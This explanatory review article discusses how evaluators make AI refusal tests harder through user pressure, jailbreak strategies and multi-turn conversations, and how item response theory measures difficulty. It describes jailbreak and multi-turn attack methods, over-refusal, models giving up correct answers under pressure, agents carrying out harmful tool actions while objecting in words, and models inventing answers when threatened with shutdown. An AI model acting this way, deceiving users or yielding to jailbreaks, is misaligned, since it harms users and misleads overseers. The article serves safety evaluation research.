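# User Pressure, Jailbreaks and Longer Conversations as Ways to Make AI Safety Tests Harder

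## What does a safety test measure, and why make it harder?

A large language model is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that writes text in reply to text. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or harassment, and a safety test checks whether this training works. The most common kind is the refusal test, which gives a model a list of harmful requests and records how many it refuses. Strong models now refuse nearly all of them when the user asks plainly, so evaluators have made the tests harder by having the user insist, disguise the request, or continue the conversation after the first refusal. Models then often comply with more requests, and it takes some care to work out how much of the change comes from the model and how much from the tester.

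### How a refusal test works

Every refusal test has a list of harmful requests, a *target model* that receives them, a *judge* that grades the replies, and a rule for turning the grades into a score. For *HarmBench*, one of the standard sets, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote the requests by hand, starting from a summary of what four AI companies forbid in their usage policies. They dropped or altered requests that many people might make for innocent reasons, such as asking for code that encrypts files, which security engineers use as well as extortionists.

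The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran eight benchmarks on up to 192 models, using each benchmark's own judge. AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests, uses a simple search for particular strings of text, while HarmBench uses a language model that reads the reply. A judge also needs a definition of failure. Mazeika and colleagues generally count a reply as a failure if the model did the forbidden thing or clearly tried to, so malicious code counts even if it would not run. They chose this definition to separate the strength of a model's safeguards from its skill. The result measures the model's willingness to help and indicates little about how much damage that help would have done.

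The *compliance rate* is the share of harmful requests on which the model gives the forbidden help. When somebody is actively trying to get round the refusals, papers usually report the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful goals, or of attempts, that the judge counts as having drawn out harmful help. For a single harmful goal *y*, Mazeika and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i), y)$$

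where the *x*'s are the *N* messages that the attacker tries, *f* gives the target model's reply to each, and *c* is the judge's verdict, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Whether a paper counts goals or attempts makes a large difference. Suppose a tester has ten goals, tries each of them five times, and gets through once on every goal. Counted by attempts the ASR is 20%. Counted by goals it is 100%. Many benchmarks print the reverse figure, the share of requests on which the model behaved safely, so that a safety score of 0.95 corresponds to a compliance rate of 5%.

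A model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called *over-refusal*. A common example is refusing to tell a programmer how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) therefore measures both unsafe replies and needless refusals. In Rivera and colleagues' data, models that did well on HarmBench and a similar test set tended to do badly on a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Over-refusal is easier to grade than harmful compliance. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models, two judges agreed almost perfectly about over-refusal (a correlation of 0.990) but much less consistently about harmful compliance.

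A refusal score can reflect several separate tendencies rather than one general readiness to refuse. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 81 models to HarmBench and found that a single underlying tendency predicted them poorly. Predictions improved when the analysis allowed for separate tendencies on direct requests, on requests inside a longer scenario, and on requests for copyrighted text. Two models with the same total score may therefore fail on different kinds of requests.

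### One request in four versions

Suppose a publisher gives a chatbot the plot of a forthcoming detective novel and instructs it not to reveal the murderer's name. A tester wants to get the name from the chatbot. Asking for it is harmless, which makes it a convenient stand-in for harmful requests.

In the plain version, she asks who did it. The chatbot declines, and the test ends after one *turn* (one user message and the model's reply).

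With *user pressure*, she still asks the question plainly, but she adds that she is the book's editor, that the catalogue goes to the printer in an hour, and that she will complain to the management if she has to ask again.

A *jailbreak strategy* changes the request itself. Now she asks for a short comic play in which two booksellers, who have both read the book, argue about its last chapter. A model that withholds the name when asked directly may still include it in a bookseller's lines.

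In the multi-turn version, she asks about the setting, then about who was in the house that night, then about alibis, and continues until one suspect remains. No single message looks like the forbidden question. Six exchanges make a six-turn conversation, though a paper that counts each message separately would report twelve turns.

The four versions are comparable because the goal is to get the same name each time. But they overlap. Someone with six turns will probably spend a couple pleading and a couple writing a play, so a tester who reports only that longer conversations succeeded more often hasn't shown which of these tactics was responsible.

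Doing this by hand for several hundred requests is tedious, so evaluators often give the tester's role to an *attacker model*, a second language model that reads the target's replies and writes the next message. For each harmful goal, an *attack budget* limits how many turns the attacker may use, whether it may discard a failed conversation and start again, and how many strategies it may try.

### Why plain tests stopped separating models

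Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, examined the results of 77 models on Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 items from conversations that people wrote to provoke harmful replies. Of the 77 models, 67 scored above 0.95. A model that scores 0.957 fails 43 items and one that scores 0.999 fails one, so a gap of about four percentage points represents a considerable difference in behaviour. Spagliardi and colleagues could still distinguish the top models with item response theory, a statistical method that accounts for how hard each item is and how well it separates safer models from less safe ones, but the models' ordinary average scores were already close to the maximum.

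Chance also makes rankings less reliable on shorter test sets. SimpleSafetyTests has only 100 requests, so a model that would refuse 95% of such requests in the long run could easily score anywhere from 91 to 99. That spread covers most of the range in which strong models now score.

Stewart and colleagues found the same crowding in HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that combines several safety sets. On three of its four refusal sets, the average pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94. The fourth, HarmBench, averaged 0.67, which left more room for higher scores, but some of that room may come from the marking, which passed a reply only if two judge models both gave it full marks.

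Test designers call this loss of information a *ceiling effect*, or saturation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, defines saturation as a test's reduced ability to distinguish the models of interest, and rejects any fixed score as the threshold. That seems right, because a test that can't rank this year's strongest models may still be good at identifying a weak one, and it can also show that a new model has got worse. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's other recent models. In multi-turn testing it did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, so those tests alone would not have revealed the decline.

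On some safety tests, models also score well below the maximum without any insistent user. AIR-Bench 2024 has 5,694 prompts across 314 narrow categories of risk, and none of the 82 models that Spagliardi and colleagues examined on it scored above 0.95. One way to make a test harder is therefore to change what the user asks for. But a lower score on new requests may only mean that the model's developer draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests in a different place. Keeping the requests the same and changing how the user asks avoids this confusion.

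OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company's recent models did almost perfectly on its standard set of forbidden requests, which OpenAI called "relatively saturated" and planned to stop publishing. The replacement set consists of harder conversations that resemble real traffic, most of them with several rounds of messages. According to the *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card, OpenAI built this set around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, so scores on it are low by design. In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card, OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average use.

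Adding a jailbreak does not always lower scores, though. OpenAI also tested GPT-5 by inserting known jailbreaks into plain harmful requests, and the reasoning version replied safely at least 99.5% of the time in all four categories of harm. Presumably developers learn to defend against well-known jailbreaks, so tests built from them saturate like any others.

### History: the tests of 2024

In early 2024, models still differed widely in how they responded to plain harmful requests. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, partly because earlier papers had used at least nine different set-ups and nobody could compare their results. One method simply sent the harmful request as written. On the 200 self-contained text requests in HarmBench, with one attempt at each, its attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 0% for Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat to 83% for Zephyr 7B,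 a small open model tuned to be helpful but not trained to avoid harmful output.

The attacks changed how the models compared. GPT-4 Turbo complied with 7% of the plain requests and Zephyr with 83%. In an attack called TAP-Transfer, an attacker model searches for disguised versions of each request, and the tester reuses them on other models. On these disguised versions, the ASR was 81.9% for GPT-4 Turbo and 88.4% for Zephyr, a much smaller gap. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4 Turbo, because the disguised versions were developed against GPT-4. Claude 2 stayed at 0%, but that may be due to filters the researchers could not switch off rather than to the model itself. A collection of jailbreak templates from the internet was less effective against GPT-4 Turbo than the plain requests, with an ASR of 1.5%.

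Each of these attacks, however long its search, ended in one message and one reply, so HarmBench as originally run was a *single-turn test*. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people write the attacks instead. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, a company that tests models commercially, and they used its experienced testers. The testers tried to get four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to comply with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. A tester had up to 30 minutes and unlimited turns for each request, and up to three testers could try the same one. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated single-turn attacks on three of the defences and took the figures for the fourth, CYGNET, from the paper that introduced it.

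| Defence | Human testers | Best single automated attack | All automated attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure is the share of the 240 goals that the attacker reached. The study's main claim is that human testers reached more than 70% of the goals against defences with single-digit rates. That fits LAT and CYGNET well enough, but the testers reached only about half the goals against RR, and DERTA's rate was already above single digits.

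About 92% of the successful conversations took more than one turn. This suggests that the extra turns helped, but it doesn't isolate their effect. The testers also had human ingenuity, colleagues who could step in, and control over the randomness of the model's replies, while two of the automated attacks had the advantage of access to the model's internals. The obvious control would have limited the same testers to a single message, but Li and colleagues leave that experiment to future work. They also warn against treating their figures as a one-to-one comparison between people and software.

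### Three axes and a budget

The human testers in 2024 combined three things that an evaluator can vary separately: how hard the user presses, which jailbreak strategy, if any, shapes the request, and how many turns the conversation has. Each is a *difficulty axis*, a feature that the evaluator can change to make the test harder while the harmful goal stays the same. Turns can be counted, and pressure can at least be ordered from a mild appeal to a threat. Strategies have no natural order, so a tester can rank them only by measuring how they affect the scores.

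Adding pressure, disguise or length also tends to increase the attack budget, which is the number of tries a tester gets. A ten-turn conversation gives the model ten chances to fail, and a tester with six strategies has six tries at each goal, so a higher ASR may come from the extra tries rather than from the change itself. For DERTA, the best single automated attack reached 35.0% of the goals. When Li and colleagues counted a goal as reached if any of the six attacks worked, the ASR was 68.3%, with the same model and requests and no extra turns.

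## What does it mean for one safety test to be harder than another?

An evaluator who calls one safety test harder than another may mean that more models fail it, that a particular model fails it more often, or that the tester puts more effort into each request. A test that is harder in one of these senses is often not harder in another. The jailbreak templates that Mazeika and colleagues tried took more work than the plain requests, yet GPT-4 Turbo complied with fewer of them. A model trained to resist a well-known jailbreak may also stop failing on it even if most other models still fail.

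A tester can easily record effort by counting turns, retries and minutes, but these counts can't show whether a test is hard because they ignore the model's replies. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on attack success rates, treats a jailbreak as a transformation that turns one harmful message into another. The tester's effort goes into finding the new message, but how hard that message is depends on how models reply to it.

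Counting failures also doesn't show by itself how hard a request is. If eight out of ten models refuse a request, the request may be easy, or the eight may be unusually safe. To tell which, an evaluator has to estimate the models' safety and the requests' difficulty together.

### Difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, does this. It starts from a table with a row for each language model and a column for each test item, filled with 1 for a safe reply and 0 for an unsafe one. The *two-parameter logistic model*, the version that most of the safety studies use, gives the chance of a safe reply as

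$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here θ (theta) is the language model's *ability*, meaning only its tendency to give replies that the judge marks as safe. The item's *difficulty*, *b*, is on the same scale. A model whose θ equals *b* has an even chance of passing, and that chance rises as θ moves above *b*. The item's *discrimination*, *a*, sets how steeply the chance rises. The function σ converts any number into a probability. The compliance rate on the item is 1 − P(safe).

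Take two models, one at θ = 1 and a safer one at θ = 3, and four items that all have *a* = 1.5.

| Difficulty of the item (*b*) | Pass rate at θ = 1 | Pass rate at θ = 3 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98.9% | 99.9% | 1 |
| 0 | 82% | 99% | 17 |
| 2 | 18% | 82% | 64 |
| 6 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1 |

Raising the item's difficulty from 0 to 2 makes it much better at separating the two models. Raising it to 6 removes that gain, because both models nearly always fail. An item at 6 is as useless for comparing them as one at −2, which both nearly always pass.

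*Fisher information* measures how much a single reply contributes to the estimate of θ. For one item it is

$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(1 - P)$$

which is largest when *P* is one half. For the safer model, the item at *b* = 2 provides 0.336 units of information, and the items at 0 and 6 provide 0.024 each. Information adds up across items, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out for tests in general, and the standard error of θ is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Pinning down the safer model to within a standard error of 0.5 would therefore take about 12 items at difficulty 2, or about 164 at difficulty 0 or 6.

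Discrimination matters even more, because the formula squares it. If the item at *b* = 2 had a discrimination of 0.5 instead of 1.5, the two models would pass it 38% and 62% of the time, and the gap would shrink from 64 points to 24. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) points out that even some strong models fail such low-discrimination items. An inconsistent judge could lower discrimination in this way. So if an evaluator adds a pressure script and the average score drops, the script may have made the test more sensitive or only added noise.

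When two items differ in discrimination, which one is harder also depends on the model. Suppose the first item has *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, and the second has *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.5. A weak model at θ = 0 passes the first 38% of the time and the second 5% of the time. A safe model at θ = 3 passes the first 73% of the time and the second 95% of the time.

The *Rasch model* rules this out by giving every item the same discrimination, so all language models face the items in the same order of difficulty. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) chose it for that reason in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*. But the assumption fits safety benchmarks badly. Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each of their eight benchmarks, and a statistical test rejected equal discrimination on all eight. (The Rasch model did better on seven of them under a criterion that heavily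 penalises extra parameters, but they attribute this to the size of the penalty.) Without equal discrimination, two language models that pass the same number of items can get different values of θ if the items one failed have higher discrimination than the items the other failed. *Position* (2025), a paper on what evaluators mean by capability, warns that readers easily misinterpret such differences.

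### How far the method helps on real benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues fitted the two-parameter formula separately to six benchmarks, using 29 to 82 models for each. Four grade free-text replies to harmful or provocative requests. The other two, SafetyBench and the biology part of WMDP, are multiple-choice. The biology questions test knowledge useful for bioweapons, so a correct answer counts as unsafe.

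On every benchmark, the estimated abilities (θ) put the models in nearly the same order as their plain scores, with rank correlations of at least 0.97, but they spread out the top-scoring models more. The 67 models that scored above 0.95 on Anthropic Red Team had θ values from 1.19 to 6.06, and 19 models that scored above 0.95 on HarmBench also had widely varying θ values.

Part of that spread comes from the change of scale. Converting pass rates of 0.957 and 0.999 into log-odds puts them 3.8 units apart, even without information about individual items. The position of a model that fails one item in a thousand also depends on a single verdict, and one more failure would double its failure rate. The estimates describe the top of the table in more useful units, but they can't replace the harder items the benchmark lacks.

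In practice, this can reduce the number of items needed to test a model. A *computerised adaptive test* starts with a mid-range guess at θ, gives the model the item that is most informative at that value, revises the guess after the reply, and repeats. Safer models soon get harder items than less safe ones, but all models are scored on the same scale. Spagliardi and colleagues took an adaptive method designed for tests of knowledge and skill and applied it to safety. They held back ten models at a time, estimated the item parameters from the rest, and checked how many adaptively chosen items were needed for the ranking of those ten to have a correlation of at least 0.90 with the full benchmark's ranking.

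| Benchmark | Items in full | Adaptive items needed | Rank correlation, adaptive | Rank correlation, same number of random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | more than 3,000 | 0.82 at 3,000 | 0.97 at 3,000 |

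The savings ranged from 80% on SimpleSafetyTests to 99.9% on AIR-Bench. Fixed short tests, which use the same items for every model, saved nearly as much. But randomly chosen items did just as well on HarmBench and better on SafetyBench, where they reached the target after about 556 items. With ten models held back, only 19 remained to estimate the parameters of more than 11,000 SafetyBench items. This may partly explain the poor result on SafetyBench, although the method worked on WMDP with equally few models.

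Rivera and colleagues had a larger group, up to 192 models, and took extra care over this problem. They split the models into two halves and used one half to pick HarmBench's 25 most discriminating items. In the other half, those items kept only 38% of their apparent discrimination, so most of it had been luck. The figure rose to 76% when they added statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values.

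With these steadier estimates, ten adaptive items predicted the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench (another set of harmful requests) and OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests that look harmful) with 18 to 34% less error than ten random items. The rank correlations were 0.92 to 0.94, at 1 to 3% of the usual cost. With 50 items, random selection worked as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive testing is therefore most useful when the test must be very short. It also only reproduces the full benchmark's result, including any flaws in that benchmark.

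### Is safety one ability or several?

The formula has a single θ, so it places all items on one line from easy to hard. This makes sense only if the items measure the same underlying tendency. To check this, Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each model on each of the eight benchmarks, then looked for a few factors that could explain the correlations between these abilities. For this check, they used the 134 models with a valid score on every item.

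One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors as follows:

- **Refusal strictness** links HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which tests whether refusals hold up when the style of a request changes. OR-Bench-Hard falls at the opposite end of this factor.
- **Truthfulness** links TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, with Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a model ought to decline.
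- **Contextual harm** links AdvBench with Health-ORSC, a set of health questions.

Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Strictness and contextual harm were related, at 0.65, but still distinguishable.

The third factor is the least certain. A second analysis, run on all the individual items, firmly supported at least two dimensions but only weakly supported a third. AdvBench, a list of blunt harmful requests, also oddly groups with health questions rather than with HarmBench. AdvBench and the health benchmark are the only two of the eight scored by searching the reply for certain strings, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method. Rivera and colleagues treat the factor names as summaries of the pattern, not as established traits.

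Safety tests can't all share a single difficulty scale if they measure even two separate factors. A model can become much stricter without becoming more truthful, so it isn't useful to call a TruthfulQA item harder or easier than a HarmBench item. Lower scores on a new version of a test may mean that it is harder or that it now measures something else.

Putting a HarmBench request inside a longer scenario seems to do a little more than make it harder. Stewart and colleagues found separate tendencies for direct requests and for requests inside a scenario, though the two were closely related, with a correlation of 0.785. After removing the copyright items, which depend heavily on what a model has memorised, they still predicted the replies better with two tendencies than with one, even though the version with one tendency let every item have its own difficulty. The improvement was small but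 appeared in all five of their splits of the data.

On 13 of 398 items, OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated ability passed at different rates, so those items were harder for one company's models. Matching the models separately on direct, scenario and copyright items left only one such item. Much of the apparent difference between the companies may have come from measuring several tendencies on one scale, though the separate matching could also have hidden some real differences.

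*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) proves that if the Rasch model holds, every pair of test items must correlate positively, so an AI model that does well on one should tend to do well on any other. But good performance on HarmBench correlates strongly with poor performance on OR-Bench-Hard, which measures over-refusal, so the two tests can't share one Rasch scale with "good behaviour" at the top.

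They do fit on one scale if its top end means "refuses more". In the analysis of individual items, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench were at one end of a single dimension and OR-Bench-Hard was at the other. But then a high θ may partly reflect over-refusal. Of the five models that Wang and colleagues used to check their method, Falcon-H1R-7B was by far the best at refusing harmful requests (θ = 3.60) and by far the worst at answering harmless ones (θ = −2.20).

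The same conflict causes problems for combined scores. When Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard as published, the opposing scores partly cancelled out, and a ranking estimated from 25 adaptively chosen items had a correlation of 0.79 with the ranking by full average. After they reversed OR-Bench-Hard so that all three benchmarks measured strictness, the correlation rose to 0.96. The reversed average is easier to measure, but it rewards over-refusal. A harder refusal test has the same weakness. It can separate very strict models more finely, but it doesn't show whether they can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. To test that, the evaluator also needs harmless requests made under the same pressure or in the same disguise.

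### Could pressure and turn counts go on the same scale?

These results come mostly from single-turn items. Rivera and colleagues collected one reply per item, and Spagliardi and colleagues limit their conclusions to one-shot benchmarks. Neither group estimated how much difficulty a threat or a fifth turn adds to a request.

Psychometricians already have a way to ask that question. In *explanatory item response theory*, which *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) traces back to a 1973 model by Gerhard Fischer, an item's difficulty depends on its features. For a safety test, the simplest version would be

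$$b = b_{\text{goal}} + b_{\text{pressure}} + b_{\text{turns}}$$

so that each harmful goal has a basic difficulty, and each level of pressure and each conversation length adds a fixed amount. An evaluator could add a term for the judge as well. The many-facet Rasch model, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes, allows for raters who are more or less severe.

This way of counting would change how people read the results. Suppose strong pressure raises an item's difficulty *b* from 0 to 2, with *a* = 1.5. Compliance rises from 18% to 82% for a model at θ = 1, and from 1% to 18% for a model at θ = 3. The first increase is almost four times the second (64 percentage points against 17), although the item became harder by the same amount for both models. Comparing percentage-point increases therefore can't show by itself whether a weak model or a strong one is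 more sensitive to pressure.

Pressure may affect some models more than others, in which case no single number would describe the difficulty of a threat, and the evaluator would have to report the effect for each model. The formula also can't distinguish a harder item from a less safe model, because it depends only on the difference θ − *b*. When Rivera and colleagues told models on every item that they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution, the estimated ability θ rose by a median of 1.69 units. Pressure might have the opposite effect, lowering θ for the length of a conversation.

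To estimate the added terms, a tester would have to test the same models on the same goals at every level of pressure and every conversation length, and publish the result for each item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing such results for AI evaluations in general. Repeated trials would also help. Wang and colleagues ran each item 40 times on each model, which let them distinguish a model that responds inconsistently to an item from an item that doesn't fit the scale.

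The usual formulas assume *local independence*, which means that once θ is known, the result on one item gives no information about the result on another. Successive turns of a conversation break this assumption because the model reads its earlier replies before writing the next one, so a ten-turn conversation doesn't count as ten separate items. A tester could treat the whole conversation as one item and run separate conversations for each length, so that the five-turn result doesn't reuse turns from another test.

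Adding new, harder items also requires a way to link them to the old scale. Wang and colleagues do this by fixing the difficulties of a set of *anchor items*. They combined each of 875 harmful requests with up to three jailbreak techniques from a published list of 397, then tested nine open models on 500 of the combinations. They kept as anchors the 293 items that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time. When a new model is too strong for these anchors, a search program looks for items that the model passes about half the time. The original nine models are then tested on those items to establish how difficult the items are.

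The number of attempts the search needs to find an item doesn't affect the item's difficulty score. The search also shows that an attacker can find items that are hard for one model in particular. It selected harmful items that one small DeepSeek model passed only about half the time, but the nine-model scale predicted that the model would pass 83% of them. For most of the other models, the predicted pass rate was close to half.

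Such a scale is less reliable at the extremes. Falcon-H1R-7B refused so much that its estimate was well above those of the original nine models, the highest of which was 1.05. After 47 new items, its estimate moved from 3.60 to 3.28. But the strongest of the nine would pass an item of that difficulty less than a tenth of the time, so the panel provides little information about exactly how hard such items are. Removing one model from the panel usually shifted an item's difficulty by only about 0.1 units, but at least one item moved by more than ten units in each of the four categories that Wang and colleagues tested.

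One of those categories, resistance to *sycophancy*, does involve pressure over several turns. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct factual answer because the user objects. The nine models spanned 4.65 units on this scale, compared with about 2.2 on each of the other three, so pressure separated them much more clearly. However, the items fitted a single scale less well. Of 15 ways of selecting them, 11 fell short of the study's standard of fit, which the other categories met easily. The selection that Wang and colleagues finally used did meet the standard.

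The order of the models changed as well. Mistral Small 3.1 and Gemma 3 12B scored almost the same on refusing harmful requests (−0.09 and −0.12) but far apart on the sycophancy scale (2.21 and −1.72). This may mean that holding out against an insistent user is a separate ability from refusing a single request. The gap may also come from the subject matter, since the sycophancy items are about facts and involve no harmful goal. Separating the two explanations would require a test that presses models on harmful requests they have already refused.

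## How does pressure from the user change what a model agrees to?

Under pressure from the user, some models give in on most of the tasks they had handled safely before. After a refusal, the user might ask again, plead, claim to be a doctor or a manager, say that time is short, threaten to replace the model, or order it not to refuse. None of this hides what the user wants, so a misunderstanding can't explain why a model gives in. Pressure that sounds stronger to a person often has less effect on a model. Much of the evidence comes from factual questions, where the model has to defend a correct answer or admit that it doesn't know one. Fewer experiments apply pressure to requests for harmful help.

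### Building a graded scale

To measure the effect of pressure alone, a tester varies the pressure and keeps the request the same. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) does this with a fixed template in which only one clause changes. Each pressure message tells the model that its answer is wrong, applies one persuasion technique in the middle clause, and asks the model to switch to another answer. The clause gives no reasons, so a model that switches has learnt nothing new about the question. The control message only asks the model to double-check. Four people who didn't know the study's design rated how much pressure each message applied. Their ratings agreed very closely (0.966, where 1 is perfect), and the messages fell into three tiers of strength.

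*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) separates the effect of repeating an answer from the effect of what else the user says with it. In all 13 conditions, the user pushes the same answer three times in fixed words. In 12 of them, an extra sentence comes before each push, such as a claim of expertise or an appeal to the consequences. In the remaining condition, the user only repeats the answer.

The same method works for harmful requests. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) wrote 108 short requests for clearly wrong actions at work, such as excluding women from a list of job applicants, and gave them to 30 models that could use software tools. Each request had a plain version and five versions that each added one sentence: an order from a superior, a deadline, a claim that colleagues do the same, a claim of prior approval, or a reminder that the model had helped before.

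They also varied the *system prompt*, the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. Across all versions and five languages, the models took a harmful action in 2.76% of trials when the system prompt told them to refuse unethical requests, and in 13.64% when it didn't. A pressure scale therefore needs the same system prompt at every level. It also needs a judge that checks what the model does, because in 8.57% of the cases in which a model made a substantive tool call, it refused or objected in words while carrying out the harmful action.

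A model should give way when the user is right, and *FIGS* (2026) criticises SYCON Bench for not testing this. SYCON Bench counts how many rounds of disagreement a model withstands, but the user in the test never offers a valid reason, so a model that also ignored good reasons would score just as well. This resembles over-refusal in a refusal test. Bonás and colleagues guard against a similar problem by including matched harmless requests, which the models completed in 82.8% of 3,300 trials.

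Levels of pressure can also differ in more than strength. SycEval, another test of whether models abandon correct answers, has four levels: a bare objection, a claim of expertise, an invented justification and a fake citation. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that when the user objects after the model has answered, only the two upper levels name the answer the user wants. They added a named answer to the lower levels and changed nothing else. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, this raised the share of replies that adopted the user's answer by 49.5 percentage points at the first level and 47.5 at the second. Some increase was inevitable, since a model can hardly adopt an answer nobody has mentioned. But anyone comparing the original second and third levels would have credited the invented justification with an effect that came largely from naming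 the answer.

### Does stronger pressure have more effect?

Even a clean scale of user pressure may not affect a model in the order its designer expects. The four raters in *Correction or Manipulation?* judged how much pressure they saw in each message, but a model may respond to something else in the message.

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) compared five kinds of pressure on five models that reason about images. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly without pressure, then had the user support a wrong answer. The figures below are averages over the five models.

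| What the user adds | Model adopts the wrong answer, pressure sent with the question | Model adopts the wrong answer, pressure sent after a first reply |
|---|---|---|
| States the wrong answer flatly | 57.9% | 51.7% |
| Claims authority | 45.1% | 34.8% |
| Says that others agree | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| Says she believes it | 30.2% | 32.6% |
| Says she is confident of it | 24.0% | 23.8% |

The flat statement had the largest effect and the declaration of confidence had the smallest. This may be because a flat statement presents the wrong answer as a fact, while talk of belief or confidence marks it as an opinion. Appeals to authority had more effect than claims that others agreed when the pressure came with the question, but less once the model had already replied. Models also differed, with Mistral Small 4 giving way most often to claims that others agreed. When Islam and colleagues reworded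 the messages, the flat statement still had the largest effect, but the order of the weaker kinds varied.

An objection with no content tends to change few answers. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), such an objection changed Mistral 7B's answers on 10.7% of questions and Gemma 2 9B's on 0.8%, in both cases less often than a stated opinion did. On Llama 3.1 8B it had about as much effect as an opinion, changing 38.6% of answers while the opinion changed 32.8%.

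*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that more aggressive challenges produced more agreement in a test of 11 wordings, each tried on 1,000 questions. But several of the aggressive wordings also included an order for the model to correct itself, which may have mattered more than the tone.

Telling a model what is at stake can even improve its behaviour. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) measured how often models distorted information under various conditions. A statement about incentives lowered the average rate from 36.7% to 32.5%. Framing the task around a goal raised distortion more often than it lowered it, but the direction varied by subject, with distortion rising for medical claims and falling for album sales. Testers therefore can't assume that a level labelled "high pressure" is harder than one labelled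 "low", and have to measure each level on each model.

### A demand to comply and a threat

An experiment posted online in 2026 tested a ladder of this kind on eight models in 5,470 evaluations. The experimenter put the pressure in the system prompt, asked about things that don't exist, such as the capital of an invented country, and counted how often a model declined to make up an answer. Most of the trials were about geography.

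| System prompt | Replies that declined to invent an answer |
|---|---|
| No pressure | 87.6% |
| Encourages an answer even when unsure | 90.7% |
| Requires a direct answer and forbids "I don't know" | 64.7% |
| Requires an answer always and forbids any refusal | 53.7% |
| Threatens models that refuse with shutdown | 51.5% |

Mild encouragement did no harm. The score fell most, by 26 points, when the system prompt first forbade the model to admit ignorance. The threat at the end lowered it by only another 2.2 points. The experimenter concluded that the demand to comply had a larger effect than the threat, as an earlier experiment on 11 models had suggested.

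The average hides a split between models. At the fourth level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still declined every time and GPT-4o declined 95.6% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 98.3% to 31.1%. (Claude also ran the experiment, as an automated agent, but the main scoring method was a fixed text search.)

The conclusion about threats is less secure than the one about demands. The ladder introduced the threat only after the demand had had most of its effect, so it doesn't show what a threat does alone. The threat also had a much larger effect on questions about invented drugs, court cases and hardware than on the geography questions. There, it cut the rate of declining from 70.5% to 44.8%, a bigger drop than the 21.5 points that followed the ban on admitting ignorance. The exact size of the drop is unreliable because that part of the experiment had only 360 evaluations and its two scoring methods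 agreed barely more than by chance, but the result is still a reason not to generalise from the geography questions.

A model declines to invent a capital city because it has no answer, but it declines to help with a crime because it has been trained to refuse. An order never to refuse could plausibly weaken both refusals, though developers train models much more directly to refuse harmful requests.

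*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough comparison. In its tests, one model played a user who kept arguing for a mistaken belief. Within five turns, Claude Sonnet 5 had accepted the belief on 42% of factual questions, but on only 9% of questions that rested on a stereotype. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 25% and 0%. In a few of the factual failures, the model couldn't answer correctly even before the user argued. Agreeing with a stereotype also differs from giving harmful help, but the gap suggests that compliance rates from factual tests would overstate how easily the same models comply with harmful requests. The method applies to harmful requests better than the numbers do. A tester can use the same ladder, find the step at which compliance rises, and try the threat with and without the demand.

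### Harmful shortcuts and lies

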